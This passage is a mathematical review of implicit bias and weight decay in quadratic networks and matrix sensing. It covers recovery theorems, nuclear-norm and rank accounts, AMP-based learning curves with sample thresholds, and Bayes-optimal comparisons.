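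Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute (A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair) and a starting point proportional to the identity. For a quadratic network, xxᵀ and zzᵀ commute only if x and z are parallel or perpendicular, so the proof covers almost no real training set. Their evidence for the general case was numerical. With 50×50 matrices of rank 2 and 300 random measurements, well below the 1,275 free entries, gradient descent from small weights recovered the matrix even at full width. On a data set of about 100,000 film ratings, it found a matrix with nuclear norm 8,876, compared with a minimum of 8,391 and 20,912 for gradient descent directly on the matrix. The factorised solution also had a slightly lower test error than the minimum-nuclear-norm one, 0.263 against 0.288. In some other experiments the nuclear norm stayed visibly above the minimum.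 They thought that the starting point might not have been small enough, that numerical error might be the cause, or that the conjecture might hold only approximately.

### Recovery from small starting weights

Li and colleagues proved recovery for measurements that satisfy RIP. Scale S* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1/κ. The student has p = d and starts from α times a rotation matrix. If RIP of rank 4r holds with constant δ at most of order 1/(κ³√r log² d), and if α and η are small enough, then after about κ log(d/α)/η steps

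‖S − S*‖²_F ≤ constant × α√d/κ².

For Gaussian measurements and constant κ, order dr² samples are enough to satisfy the condition on δ, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds until step 1/(η√(dκα)). Ignoring constants, with d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, training reaches S* after 28/η steps and can continue to 10,000/η steps without overfitting, so early stopping is unnecessary over that range.

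The proof for a teacher with one unit shows where the low rank comes from. Let S* = uuᵀ with u of length one, and split the weights as

W = suᵀ + E, with s = Wu and Eu = 0.

The vector s is the signal and E the error. Recovery means ‖s‖ = 1 and E = 0, while at the start both have size α. With unlimited Gaussian data M(X) = X, and substituting the split into the update gives

s ← (1 + η(1 − ‖s‖²))s − ηEEᵀs,

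E ← (I − ηWWᵀ)E.

While the weights are small, the signal grows by a factor of about 1 + η per step, and it stops growing at ‖s‖ = 1. The error never grows, because the teacher's output does not depend on the directions perpendicular to u and gradient descent does not push the weights in those directions.

With finite data, M(S − S*) also contains noise. The difference S − S* is a matrix of rank at most 4 plus the remainder EᵀE, whose nuclear norm ‖E‖²_F stays small, so the earlier RIP bounds apply. The error can now grow, but slowly. Its spectral norm satisfies

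‖E‖ after the step ≤ (1 + 2ηδ)‖E‖ + 2ηδ‖s‖.

Li and colleagues split training in two at ‖s‖ = ½. Before that, the signal grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/3 per step. With δ = 0.01 and α = 10⁻³, the signal grows 500-fold in this stage, while the error already present grows by a factor of at most about 500^{6δ} ≈ 1.45. The signal also adds new error to E, but because the signal grows geometrically, almost all of this comes from the last few steps, and the total is about 3δ. The paper's bound for the whole stage is 9δ. After ‖s‖ = ½, the signal approaches 1 within order log(1/δ)/η further steps, and E gains at most about 4ηδ in each, so the final error is of order δ log(1/δ).

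This bound depends on δ, so starting from smaller weights does not improve it. The full theorem avoids this problem by replacing the fixed direction u with an r-dimensional subspace that moves during training. At every step, the matrix I − ηM that updates the weights also updates the subspace. The part of W inside the subspace then never adds to the part outside, which stays below 4α while the signal grows. For r > 1, the teacher's directions also grow at different speeds, which is the main reason the general proof is much longer.

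### The theorem for quadratic networks

For the network itself, given the order of dr⁵κ⁶ samples mentioned earlier (up to logarithms), the test error of a student with p = d is at most a constant times dκα over a similar range of steps. Li and colleagues prove this only for gradient descent with truncation and rescaling. The rescaling multiplies all weights after each step by

1/(1 − η(tr S − tr S*)).

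Without this factor, the trace term also makes weights outside the teacher's directions grow, at 5/7 of the rate within them in the earlier example with r = 5. If we ignore the slowdown as the student's outputs approach the labels, these weights reach about α^{2/7} ≈ 0.14 by the time those in the teacher's directions grow from α = 10⁻³ to 1. Li and colleagues assume that the algorithm is given the exact value of tr S*. They leave the effect of estimation error and ordinary gradient descent to future work.

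The sample count limits the theorem's usefulness for networks of moderate size. Linear algebra can identify any teacher from d(d + 1)/2 samples. For κ = 1 and r = 5, dr⁵ is 3,125d, which is smaller only if d exceeds about 6,250, even before including constants and logarithms.

Uniqueness gives a stronger conclusion than the theorem, with a shorter argument. When p ≥ d, every local minimum is global, so once order rd plain samples determine the matrix, every local minimum has S = S*. This holds for starting weights of any size and requires no truncation, rescaling or knowledge of tr S*. It also needs fewer samples than the theorem, by a factor of order r⁴κ⁶.

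The landscape argument alone does not bound the training time, but for p > d an approximate version of it does. Suppose the gradient with respect to W has norm at most ε_g and no direction has curvature below −ε_H. Some q with qᵀW = 0 always exists, so uᵀGu ≥ −ε_H/2 for every unit vector u. Since F(S*) = 0, convexity gives

F(S) ≤ ⟨G, S⟩ − ⟨G, S*⟩ ≤ ½(ε_g‖W‖_F + ε_H tr S*).

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for full-rank teachers and note that several algorithms, including gradient descent with added noise, find such points in polynomial time. The derivation above does not depend on the teacher's rank. The stability bound of Kabanava and colleagues then implies that a small training error means a small distance from S*.

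With plain inputs, positive output weights and enough samples to make the solution unique, gradient descent finds that solution efficiently but does not select among alternatives. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi make the same point about PSD measurement matrices, and say that implicit regularisation is meaningless in that case. Their own results concern Gaussian measurement matrices, where more than one solution can fit the data and training still affects which one is found.

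### Which measurements the simulations used

Li and colleagues also ran simulations, mostly with full Gaussian measurement matrices. In these, the student started from W = αI and was trained on n = 5dr samples, with r = 5. The gap between training and test error narrowed as α decreased. With α = 1, the relative training error fell below 10⁻⁴ while the relative test error stayed on the order of 10⁻¹. With α = 0.01, the test error was still falling after 100,000 steps.

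For Gaussian measurements and a rank-5 teacher with d = 100, the cone argument behind the d(d + 1)/4 threshold implies that the PSD matrix fitting the data becomes unique at about 2,770 samples. This experiment has n = 2,500, so many PSD matrices fit the data, and the one gradient descent finds depends on its initialisation.

Another experiment with Gaussian matrices compared gradient descent on W with gradient descent on S followed by projection onto the PSD matrices, using a rank-one teacher and between 5d and 35d samples. Gradient descent on W consistently recovered S*. The projected method did much worse, and its results were worse at d = 150 than at d = 100. Both methods search the same set of matrices, so the difference comes from the multiplicative updates. The noise in M(S − S*) is spread over all directions, and multiplying it by W suppresses it in directions where the weights are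 small.

Li and colleagues describe their last experiment as the quadratic-network setting. They ran stochastic gradient descent, with one random sample per step, from W = I with d = 100, r = 5 and 2,500 samples. The training error fell to 10⁻⁷, but the test error remained large. They do not specify the measurement matrices, which were most likely Gaussian, as in the other experiments, because plain matrices xxᵀ are hard to reconcile with this result. Trace minimisation needs only about 3rd = 1,500 samples here, and the threshold for uniqueness with plain data is probably close to that. With 2,500 plain samples, a training error of 10⁻⁷ should therefore mean a similarly small test error. If the matrices were Gaussian, the result is good evidence that large starting weights lead to poor solutions in Gaussian matrix sensing, but it does not show that they do so in an ordinary quadratic network.

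### Any width, and one rank at a time

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi extended the RIP theorem to every width p ≥ r. They require RIP of rank 2r + 1 with δ at most of order 1/(κ²√r), which Gaussian measurements satisfy with order dr²κ⁴ samples. Unlike in the earlier theorem, δ need not shrink with α, so the starting weights can be arbitrarily small for a fixed data set. Dividing α by 10 reduces their bound on the Frobenius error by a factor of about 20 and adds only a fixed number of steps.

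In this analysis, training has three phases. In the first, S is negligible, so M(S − S*) ≈ −M(S*), and t steps multiply the starting weights by (I + ηM(S*))ᵗ. This is the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvectors, applied to M(S*). It turns the weights towards the teacher's directions while the weights are still tiny. In the second phase, the weights in all r directions grow until they are no longer small, and in the third, S converges to S*. Extra width shortens the first phase because a wider random start overlaps more with the teacher's directions. For d = 100 and κ = 1, the bound on the length of this phase is about 2.7 times smaller at p = 100 than at p = 10. The result covers all widths, but it requires α to be exponentially small in κ.

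With unequal teacher eigenvalues the directions appear one after another. For unlimited Gaussian data and a start proportional to the identity, the student's eigenvalue s_i in a direction with teacher eigenvalue λ_i follows

ds_i/dt = 2s_i(λ_i − s_i).

The student's i-th eigenvalue reaches half of λ_i at about time ln(λ_i/α²)/(2λ_i). For α = 10⁻³, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = ½, these times are 6.9 and 13.1. At time 10 the student's first eigenvalue is 0.998 and its second is 0.02, so its matrix is nearly rank one. Ma and colleagues describe a later analysis proving that gradient descent in matrix sensing progresses in this way from rank one up to rank r. Xu and colleagues credit several groups, including Jin and co-authors, with showing that gradient descent learns simple models before complex ones.

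### Small norm or low rank?

Under RIP, S* has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm among the matrices that fit the data, so recovering it does not show whether gradient descent is biased towards low rank or small nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) raised this objection to the theorem of Li and colleagues. In its experiments on matrix completion, factorised training matched the minimum nuclear norm when many entries were observed, but sometimes did not when fewer were. The paper suggests that perhaps no single norm describes the bias.

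*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a counterexample to the 2017 conjecture. The observed entries of a symmetric 4×4 matrix are 1 at (1, 3), R at (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images. One PSD interpolator has rank two, with R on the diagonal and 1 or R everywhere else. Another is vvᵀ with v = (1, R, 1, R). The table compares them for R = 100. Its last column gives the sharpness of the training error at each solution, measured as the sum of the curvatures in all weight directions.

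| | Rank-two solution | Rank-one solution |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 400 | 20,002 |
| Total curvature (up to a constant factor) | 600 | 20,004 |

Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and starting weights reaches the rank-one solution, whose nuclear norm is 50 times the minimum. The paper explains this by greedy low-rank learning. The learned matrix leaves zero along the fastest-growing direction and stays nearly rank one until the gradient vanishes. If the error is not zero at that point, training adds another direction. In this example, every rank-one matrix at which the gradient vanishes already fits the data, so training stops at rank one.

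*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) proves that in some matrix completion problems, with probability at least one half over the random initialisation, every norm of the learned matrix grows towards infinity while its rank essentially falls to the minimum. A 2×2 matrix shows how both can happen at once. Suppose both off-diagonal entries are 1, the lower-right entry is 0, and the upper-left entry c is missing. The determinant is −1, so no choice of c gives rank one. But as c grows, one singular value approaches 0 and the matrix gets closer to rank one. The nuclear norm, √(c² + 4), grows too, and is smallest at c = 0, where the two singular values are equal. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) restates these findings and presents rank minimisation as a more useful description than norm minimisation.

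These examples weaken the nuclear-norm account for matrix factorisation in general, but they apply only partly to ordinary quadratic networks. The observed entries in the examples are off-diagonal, and each corresponds to a difference between a network's outputs at two inputs. With plain inputs and positive output weights, all interpolators have nearly the same nuclear norm once n is well above d, so the norm cannot diverge and hardly distinguishes between them. With centred data or output weights of both signs, the nuclear norm can vary widely between interpolators, so the dispute matters more.

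### Flat minima

A third account holds that training prefers flat minima, around which the error rises slowly. Xu and colleagues list a preference for particular local landscapes among the known biases of gradient methods. For quadratic networks we can compute flatness directly. At an interpolator, the total curvature of the training error is (2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(x_i)‖²_F, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to W. For the plain network ∇f(x) = 2Wxxᵀ, whose squared norm is 4‖x‖²f(x). Since f(x_i) = y_i, the total curvature is

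(8/n) Σᵢ ‖x_i‖²y_i.

This depends only on the data, so all interpolators of a plain network with positive output weights are equally flat by this measure.

For centred data the same calculation gives a quantity that depends only on the data, plus

(8 tr S/n) Σᵢ (‖x_i‖² − 1).

The flattest interpolator is then exactly the one with the smallest trace. With output weights of +1 and −1 and many more samples than dimensions, the total curvature is close to 8(d + 2) times the sum of the squared weights. Its minimum over all networks that compute the same function is 8(d + 2) times the nuclear norm of S.

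Flatness therefore favours nearly the same solutions as the nuclear norm, and the 4×4 example is also evidence against flatness as an explanation of what gradient descent finds, because gradient descent ends at the far sharper solution. That result assumes infinitesimal steps. With a finite step size η, a small deviation in a direction of curvature h is multiplied by 1 − ηh at each step, so it grows if h exceeds 2/η. Large steps prevent gradient descent from settling at sharp minima, so the outcome can depend on the step size as well as the starting weights.

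Xu and colleagues found a related effect of large steps when the data come from changing sources, such as different hospitals. In their model, the labels reflect a low-rank matrix common to all sources plus a component that varies between them. Training on the pooled data learns the common matrix plus the average of the varying component. Under RIP, with suitable bounds on the variation, training on one source at a time with large steps recovers nearly the common matrix alone. This happens because the updates are multiplicative. Suppose that the step size is 1 and that, in some direction, the varying component has strength 0.9 in one source and −0.7 in the other. The average strength is 0.1, so on pooled data small weights in that direction grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. If training alternates between the sources, two steps multiply the weights by 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, so they shrink towards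 zero.

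## Weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty: exact learning curves

Without a penalty, the matrix that gradient descent finds can depend on the starting weights and the step size. Weight decay adds the trace of S to the objective, and when p ≥ d every local minimum of that objective is global. For Gaussian inputs and large d, Erba and colleagues calculated the learning curve, which is the test error at this minimum as a function of the number of samples, including all constants. The recovery theorems for matrix sensing give only the number of samples needed, up to an unknown factor.

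### The problem in terms of S

In their setting the teacher's width r and the student's width p grow in proportion to the input dimension d, with p ≥ d, and the number of samples n grows in proportion to d². What matters is therefore the target width ratio r/d and the sample ratio n/d². Teacher and student are centred, and the labels may contain Gaussian noise of variance v. Both networks have their outputs scaled so that the eigenvalues of the two matrices stay of order one as d grows:

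S = WᵀW/√(pd),  S* = W*ᵀW*/√(rd),  f(x) = ⟨Z, S⟩ with Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√d.

The running example is a teacher with r/d = 0.2 and independent standard normal weights. Four fifths of the eigenvalues of S* are zero, and for large d the others lie between 0.68 and 4.68. The test error is e = (1/d)‖S − S*‖²_F, which includes the paper's factor ½. A student that always outputs zero has a test error of 1.2.

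With this scaling, training with weight decay λ means minimising

Σᵢ (y_i − ⟨Z_i, S⟩)² + λ′d tr S, with λ′ = λ√(p/d),

over PSD matrices S. Once p ≥ d, the width appears only in λ′, which is why networks of different widths have the same test error once λ is adjusted. To make sure that there is only one minimiser, Erba and colleagues add a small multiple of ‖S‖²_F, which makes the objective strictly convex, and let that multiple go to zero at the end.

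### Replacing the inputs by Gaussian matrices

Each measurement matrix Z_i has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries but depends on only d random numbers, so its entries are strongly dependent. For example, the product of its entries in positions (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) is proportional to (x₁x₂x₃)² and is never negative. Using Gaussian universality, Erba and colleagues replace Z_i with a symmetric matrix G_i whose entries are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it. The entries of Z_i have the same means and variances and are also uncorrelated.

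The central limit theorem suggests why it might work. The objective depends on Z_i only through numbers of the form ⟨Z_i, H⟩, where H is the difference between a candidate S and S*. If H has eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, then

⟨Z_i, H⟩ = (1/√d) Σ_j h_j(g_j² − 1)

with independent standard normal g_j. This is a sum of d independent terms, so it is nearly normal when no single h_j dominates. Its variance is 2‖H‖²_F/d, and ⟨G_i, H⟩ is exactly normal with that variance.

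The approximation requires H to have many eigenvalues of comparable size. If H has k equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, the skewness of ⟨Z_i, H⟩, which would be zero for a normal variable, is 2√2/√k. This is 2.8 for k = 1, 0.63 for k = 20 and 0.09 for k = 1,000. A teacher whose width grows in proportion to d meets the requirement, but a teacher with one hidden unit does not, because its centred label is (u·x)² − 1 up to scale, which stays skewed however large d is.

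Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied this failure for ridge regression on the products x_jx_k. With a one-unit teacher, the trained predictor keeps a chi-squared component (the distribution of a squared normal variable) that the Gaussian model lacks. The Gaussian model still predicts the errors correctly when the training and test losses are both quadratic, but gives wrong values when either is not, for example when one trains with the hinge loss or counts misclassified examples. Weight decay on a quadratic network uses quadratic losses but a different penalty, so this result suggests, but does not prove, that the Gaussian predictions also hold there for narrow teachers.

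### What has been proved about the replacement

A central limit theorem for one fixed H is not enough, because training chooses S after seeing the data. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, use a uniform version: the distributions of ⟨Z, S⟩ and ⟨G, S⟩ approach each other at the same rate for all symmetric S whose eigenvalues lie within a fixed bound. Maillard and Bandeira had proved this for Gaussian inputs in their work on ellipsoid fitting. Xu, Maillard and colleagues then connect the two models through the mixed matrices

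cos(t)Z_i + sin(t)G_i,

which equal Z_i at t = 0 and G_i at t = π/2. They show that moving along this path changes a certain average, the log-likelihood of the labels averaged over possible teachers and divided by d², by an amount that vanishes as d grows. From this they prove a formula for the lowest test error that any method can reach. It covers teachers with random weights and r/d different from 1, and labels with some noise.

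For weight decay, Erba and colleagues apply the same path to the minimum of the training objective. To get the test error, they add a small multiple of ⟨S, S*⟩ to the objective. The slope of the minimum with respect to that multiple is ⟨Ŝ, S*⟩, where Ŝ is the minimiser. Since the minimum is concave in the multiple and has the same limit in both models, its slopes also agree in the limit. A similar argument gives ‖Ŝ‖²_F, and the two quantities determine the test error. This is the least complete step in their derivation, because they sketch the argument and cite theorems for closely related problems instead of giving a full proof.

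### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) is an iterative algorithm whose error one can predict exactly at every step when the measurement matrices are Gaussian. For this problem it repeats three operations:

r_i ← y_i − ⟨Z_i, S⟩ + (D/n) r_i^{old}

R ← S + (d/2n) Σᵢ r_iZ_i

S ← (R − θI)₊

It computes the prediction errors r_i, uses them to correct S, then subtracts θ from every eigenvalue of the result and sets the negative ones to zero (the subscript +). Subtracting θ accounts for the trace penalty, and setting negative eigenvalues to zero enforces the PSD constraint. The factor d/(2n) is the right scale because Σᵢ ⟨Z_i, H⟩Z_i is close to (2n/d)H when n is large.

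The unusual part is the term (D/n) r_i^{old}, which adds back a fraction of the previous step's errors. Every step uses the same measurement matrices, so S already depends on them, and this dependence distorts the next correction. The added term cancels the distortion to leading order. D measures how strongly S responds to changes in R. As a result, R behaves at every step like the teacher's matrix plus fresh noise,

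R ≈ S* + τG,

where G is a new Gaussian matrix with the same variances as the G_i.

The size of the noise follows from a short calculation. Each r_i has variance 2e + v, where e is the current test error. Summing n such terms, each multiplied by an entry of variance 1/d, and scaling by d/2n gives an off-diagonal entry of variance (2e + v)d/(4n). This must equal τ²/d, so

τ² = (2e + v)d²/(4n).

With r/d = 0.2, n = 0.3d² and no label noise, AMP starts from S = 0 with e = 1.2, so τ² = 2. The eigenvalues of the noise spread from −2.8 to 2.8, which hides many of the teacher's eigenvalues. The cut reduces the error, which reduces the noise at the next step, and so on. Erba and colleagues choose θ at each step so that AMP's fixed point is exactly the minimiser of the convex problem. AMP's errors at that point are therefore those of the trained network.

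Nguyen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Quantitative Universality of Approximate Message Passing for Rank-One Quadratic Sensing*, proved that the algorithm's test error and the eigenvalue statistics of its iterates differ by at most order 1/√d between the measurements Z_i and G_i. The theorem covers a fixed number of steps and requires the function applied to the eigenvalues to be bounded, with four bounded derivatives. The algorithm above shifts the eigenvalues and cuts them off at zero. This function is unbounded and has a kink, so the theorem does not cover it. In their simulations at d = 500, the eigenvalue distributions also agreed for an unbounded function, which suggests that the restriction on the function is a limitation of the proof.

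The same theorem allows a teacher with one dominant eigenvalue as long as the labels are linear in S*, apart from noise. When the teacher's output was instead rounded to three values to produce the labels, the two models differed if one eigenvalue dominated. With all eigenvalues bounded, the average squared norm of the iterates differed by less than 0.002 between the models at d = 1,000. When one eigenvalue accounted for 90 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm, the difference stayed near 0.14 at d = 400, 800 and 1,000.

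### The learned matrix

The result for the trained network is

Ŝ ≈ (S* + τG − θI)₊,

in the sense that both sides have the same test error and the same distribution of eigenvalues in the limit. The learned matrix is the teacher's matrix plus noise, with its eigenvalues shifted down by θ and cut at zero. Two equations fix the noise level τ and the shift θ. The noise equation is the one above, with e now the test error of the right-hand side, so that τ depends on itself. The shift equation is

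θ = λ′d²/(4(n − D)).

The formula for θ comes from the directions in which Ŝ has positive eigenvalues. At the minimum, the gradients of the penalty and the squared error cancel in these directions, so 2 Σᵢ (y_i − ⟨Z_i, Ŝ⟩)Z_i acts like λ′d times the identity. Once AMP has converged, its errors r_i are the training errors divided by 1 − D/n. Substituting both into the formula for R shows that R exceeds Ŝ by λ′d²/(4(n − D)) in these directions, and this excess is θ by definition.

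D counts the effective number of parameters. It is a sum over all pairs of eigenvalues of R, including each eigenvalue paired with itself. A pair contributes 1 if both eigenvalues exceed θ and 0 if neither does. If only ρ_j exceeds θ and ρ_k does not, the pair contributes (ρ_j − θ)/(ρ_j − ρ_k), which is at most one. When k eigenvalues survive the cut, D is therefore at most kd − k(k − 1)/2, the number of free parameters of a rank-k matrix, and the shift makes it smaller. As the training errors are 1 − D/n times the r_i, the average squared training error is

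(1 − D/n)²(2e + v),

where 2e + v is the average squared error on a new noisy label. This gives the generalisation gap exactly, and the student's width does not enter except through λ′.

Erba and colleagues write both equations in terms of J(τ, θ), the average squared eigenvalue of the right-hand side. D is then d²/(4τ) times the derivative of J with respect to τ. They need only the eigenvalue distribution of S* + τG, not the eigenvectors of S*. For a teacher with random weights, they obtain this distribution by solving a cubic equation at each point. Defilippis and colleagues use the same nuclear-norm problem for teachers whose eigenvalues decay like a power law.

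For example, with r/d = 0.2, n = d², λ′ = 0.4 and no label noise, the equations give θ ≈ 0.12, τ ≈ 0.04 and a test error of about 0.0035, which is 0.3 per cent of the error of always predicting zero. In the directions where the teacher's matrix is zero, the noise has eigenvalues of at most about 0.074. These are below θ, so the learned matrix has rank exactly r, however wide the student is. Almost all of the test error comes from shrinking the teacher's r nonzero eigenvalues by θ, and this part vanishes only as λ goes to zero.

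The theorem also covers some students with p < d. If the minimiser over all PSD matrices has rank at most p, a student of width p can represent it, so the error formula still holds for the student's global minima. In the example, a width of r is enough. But when p < d, gradient descent can get stuck in minima that are not global.

### Thresholds without label noise

Without label noise, letting λ go to zero selects the interpolator with the smallest trace. Above a certain number of samples, which Erba and colleagues call the strong-recovery threshold, this interpolator is S* itself. Above a larger number, the interpolation threshold, S* is the only PSD interpolator, so the trace no longer matters.

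Both thresholds follow from the noise equation for small τ. Suppose the test error of the shifted and cut matrix is e = Kτ² near S*. Inserting it into τ² = 2e·d²/(4n) multiplies τ² by Kd²/(2n) at each step of AMP. The error shrinks to zero if this factor is below one, which means n > (K/2)d². For r/d = 0.2,

K = 0.36 + 0.16c² + 0.64A(c).

The 0.36 is noise that affects the teacher's r directions. These are a fifth of all directions, so they involve 1 − 0.8² of the matrix entries, and the cut leaves this noise unchanged. The other terms depend on the shift θ = cτ√0.8, scaled this way because the noise in the other d − r directions has eigenvalues between −2τ√0.8 and 2τ√0.8. Shifting the teacher's eigenvalues adds 0.16c², and noise above the cut in the other directions adds 0.64A(c). Here A(c) is the mean of max(x − c, 0)² when x follows the semicircle law, which has density √(4 − x²)/(2π)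 between −2 and 2 and describes the eigenvalues of G.

| Shift c | 0 | 0.66 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the teacher's directions | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cost of shifting the teacher's eigenvalues | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Noise above the cut elsewhere | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Required n/d² (half the sum) | 0.34 | 0.256 | 0.275 | 0.50 |

The strong-recovery threshold corresponds to the best c. At the minimum of K, the average excess over c (not squared) equals c/4, and this is the equation that Erba and colleagues give for r/d = 0.2. Both sides are about 0.164 at c = 0.657, and the sample ratio there is 0.2556. The interpolation threshold corresponds to c = 0, when only the PSD constraint acts and there is no penalty. For general r < d it is

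n/d² = (1 + 2(r/d) − (r/d)²)/4,

which gives 0.34.

For d = 100 and r = 20, these ratios amount to about 2,556 and 3,400 samples, compared with 5,050 for linear regression. Between 2,556 and 3,400 samples, many networks have zero training error, and the one with the smallest weights matches the teacher. Below 2,556, it no longer does. A method that knows how the teacher's weights were drawn needs fewer samples than weight decay does.

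The calculation also separates the effect of the penalty from that of the PSD constraint. A student with at least d output weights of each sign has no such constraint, and weight decay shrinks both its positive and negative eigenvalues towards zero. Noise then remains on both sides of the cut, which doubles its term in K. The best c becomes about 0.87 and the threshold about 0.286, or 2,860 samples for d = 100. With the penalty present, removing the constraint therefore adds only about 300 samples, whereas recovery without either takes all 5,050.

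### Narrow teachers

The table gives both thresholds for other teacher widths, with the number of free parameters of S* for comparison. All values are divided by d².

| r/d | Free parameters of S* | Smallest-trace interpolator is S* | All PSD interpolators equal S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.274 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |

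For teachers with r ≥ d, the interpolation and strong-recovery thresholds are both ½, and weight decay gives no advantage. The difference between them grows as the teacher gets narrower. As r/d goes to zero, the interpolation threshold stays at ¼, the value for random labels, while the strong-recovery threshold approaches 3·r·d samples. Of these, r·d come from noise in the teacher's directions and 2·r·d come from the shift, because c must rise to 2 to remove all the noise elsewhere.

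The threshold approaches 3rd slowly as r/d falls. It is 2.3rd at r/d = 0.01, 1.8rd at 0.05 and 1.3rd at 0.2. With d = 100 and r = 5, the equations give about 920 samples, while the limiting formula gives 1,500. The formula therefore overestimates the threshold for most networks people would simulate.

In the same limit, Erba and colleagues find a closed form for the learning curve. With a = n/(rd) and no label noise, the test error of the smallest-trace interpolator is

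- 1 for a ≤ ½,
- (2/9)a(4 − √(6a − 2))² for ½ < a ≤ 3,
- 0 for a ≥ 3.

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and a learner with fewer than rd/2 samples does no better. The error falls to about 0.89 at a = 1 and 0.31 at a = 2. The change at a = ½ comes from a known property of random matrices. If the teacher's nonzero eigenvalues are rescaled to 1, they can be distinguished from the noise eigenvalues in S* + τG only if τ < 1. With e = 1, the noise equation gives τ² = 1/(2a), which is below 1 exactly when a > ½.

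These formulas apply when d grows first and r/d shrinks afterwards, so the teacher still has many hidden units. They do not directly describe a teacher with one unit, for which the central limit argument fails.

With label noise and a fixed penalty, the error in the narrow limit falls like (3v/2)·rd/n for large n. The constant comes from the same three parts, with noise in the teacher's directions contributing a third of the error and the shift two thirds.

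### Label noise and the double-descent peak

When the labels contain noise, the smallest-trace interpolator fits the noise too. As samples are added, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Theorists often plot double descent against model size, but here widening the student beyond d changes nothing, so the peak appears only as a function of the number of samples.

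The peak is easiest to calculate for a student with output weights of both signs and no penalty. Above n = d²/2 no shift or cut acts, so the learned matrix is S* + τG and its test error is τ². Inserting e = τ² into the noise equation gives

e = (v/2)/(2n/d² − 1).

For v = 0.5, the test error is 0.25 at n = d², 0.5 at n = 0.75d² and 2.5 at n = 0.55d². The last value is about twice the error of predicting zero for a teacher with r/d = 0.2. The test error diverges as n approaches d²/2. The estimator here is ordinary least squares with d²/2 unknowns, and the peak has the same position and height for every teacher.

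With positive output weights, the peak in the learning curve is finite because the PSD interpolators form a bounded set when n exceeds d²/4, which limits how far any of them can be from S*. The peak moves with the interpolation threshold, which depends on the teacher and the noise level. For a signed network, the set of interpolators is unbounded until n reaches d²/2.

Weight decay flattens the peak. With λ > 0, D stays below n, the student does not fit the noise completely, and the shift removes part of the noise. In Erba and colleagues' learning curves for v = 0.5, the cusp at the threshold develops only as λ becomes small.

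### Experiments and limits

The formulas hold for infinite d, but they closely match simulations of moderate size. For r/d = 0.2 and no label noise, Erba and colleagues trained the weights by gradient descent at d = 300, with 16 random repetitions for each number of samples. The weights started with standard deviation 0.001, and training ran for 10,000 steps. The measured test errors follow the predicted curve even where the error is very small. Small starting weights favour low rank even without a penalty, so these runs do not test whether the outcome depends on the starting point. For λ > 0, the absence of bad local minima supports the conclusion that it does not.

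The experiments used label noise of variance 0.5 and λ = 0.02, and solved the same problem in two ways. One optimised the weights with L-BFGS, a gradient-based method, at d = 300. The other solved the matrix problem with a general convex solver at d = 50 and d = 100. Both agreed with the formula, so the limit is already useful at d = 50. At d = 400, the singular values of the trained weight matrices also had the predicted distribution, including the share of zeros.

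Erba and colleagues state the error formula as a theorem for λ > 0, subject to the universality step described above. From it they derive the thresholds, the limit λ → 0 and the narrow-teacher curve, using expansions that they do not make fully rigorous. The strong-recovery threshold agrees with earlier results by Donoho, Gavish and Montanari on nuclear-norm minimisation from Gaussian measurements. Erba and colleagues work out the examples for teachers with random weights, and expect the same thresholds for any teacher whose nonzero eigenvalues are bounded away from zero.

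The main limits stated in the paper are the random inputs, the quadratic activation, the single hidden layer and the requirement p ≥ d. The theorem describes the minimum of the objective, not how long gradient descent takes to reach it. It also applies only to centred networks. For a plain network without a bias, the gap between the two thresholds largely disappears, because the average label reveals the teacher's trace.

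## How close training comes to the best possible error

With r/d = 0.2 and no label noise, training with vanishing weight decay recovers the teacher's matrix from about 0.256d² samples. In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) calculated the minimum number of samples any method would need when the teacher's width is proportional to the input dimension. For r/d = 0.2, this minimum is 0.18d², the number of free parameters of S*. They also ran gradient descent with fewer samples than that and found that a single run has about twice the lowest possible error.

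### The benchmark

Suppose a learner knows everything about how the data are generated except the values of the teacher's weights. It knows the width r, the variance v of the label noise, and that the weights are independent standard normal variables. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible weight matrix given the training data. The learner minimises its expected squared error on a new input by averaging the outputs of all possible teachers, weighted by these probabilities. The test error of this prediction is the Bayes-optimal error.

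The average of many quadratic networks is itself a quadratic network, which is not true of most architectures. A quadratic network's output is linear in S, so averaging the outputs is the same as averaging the matrices. The optimal predictor is therefore a single quadratic network whose matrix is the posterior average of S. It may have to be wider than the teacher, because an average of rank-r matrices can have any rank up to d.

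The regime of interest is a number of samples n of order d², because with n only proportional to d, no method predicts the output of such a teacher better than linear regression, and the predictions are poor. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) derived this for general activations in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*. In their experiments, neural networks outperformed kernel methods at n of order d², but they left the optimal error in that regime as an open problem. Maillard and colleagues solved it for the quadratic activation.

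### From many measurements to one noisy matrix

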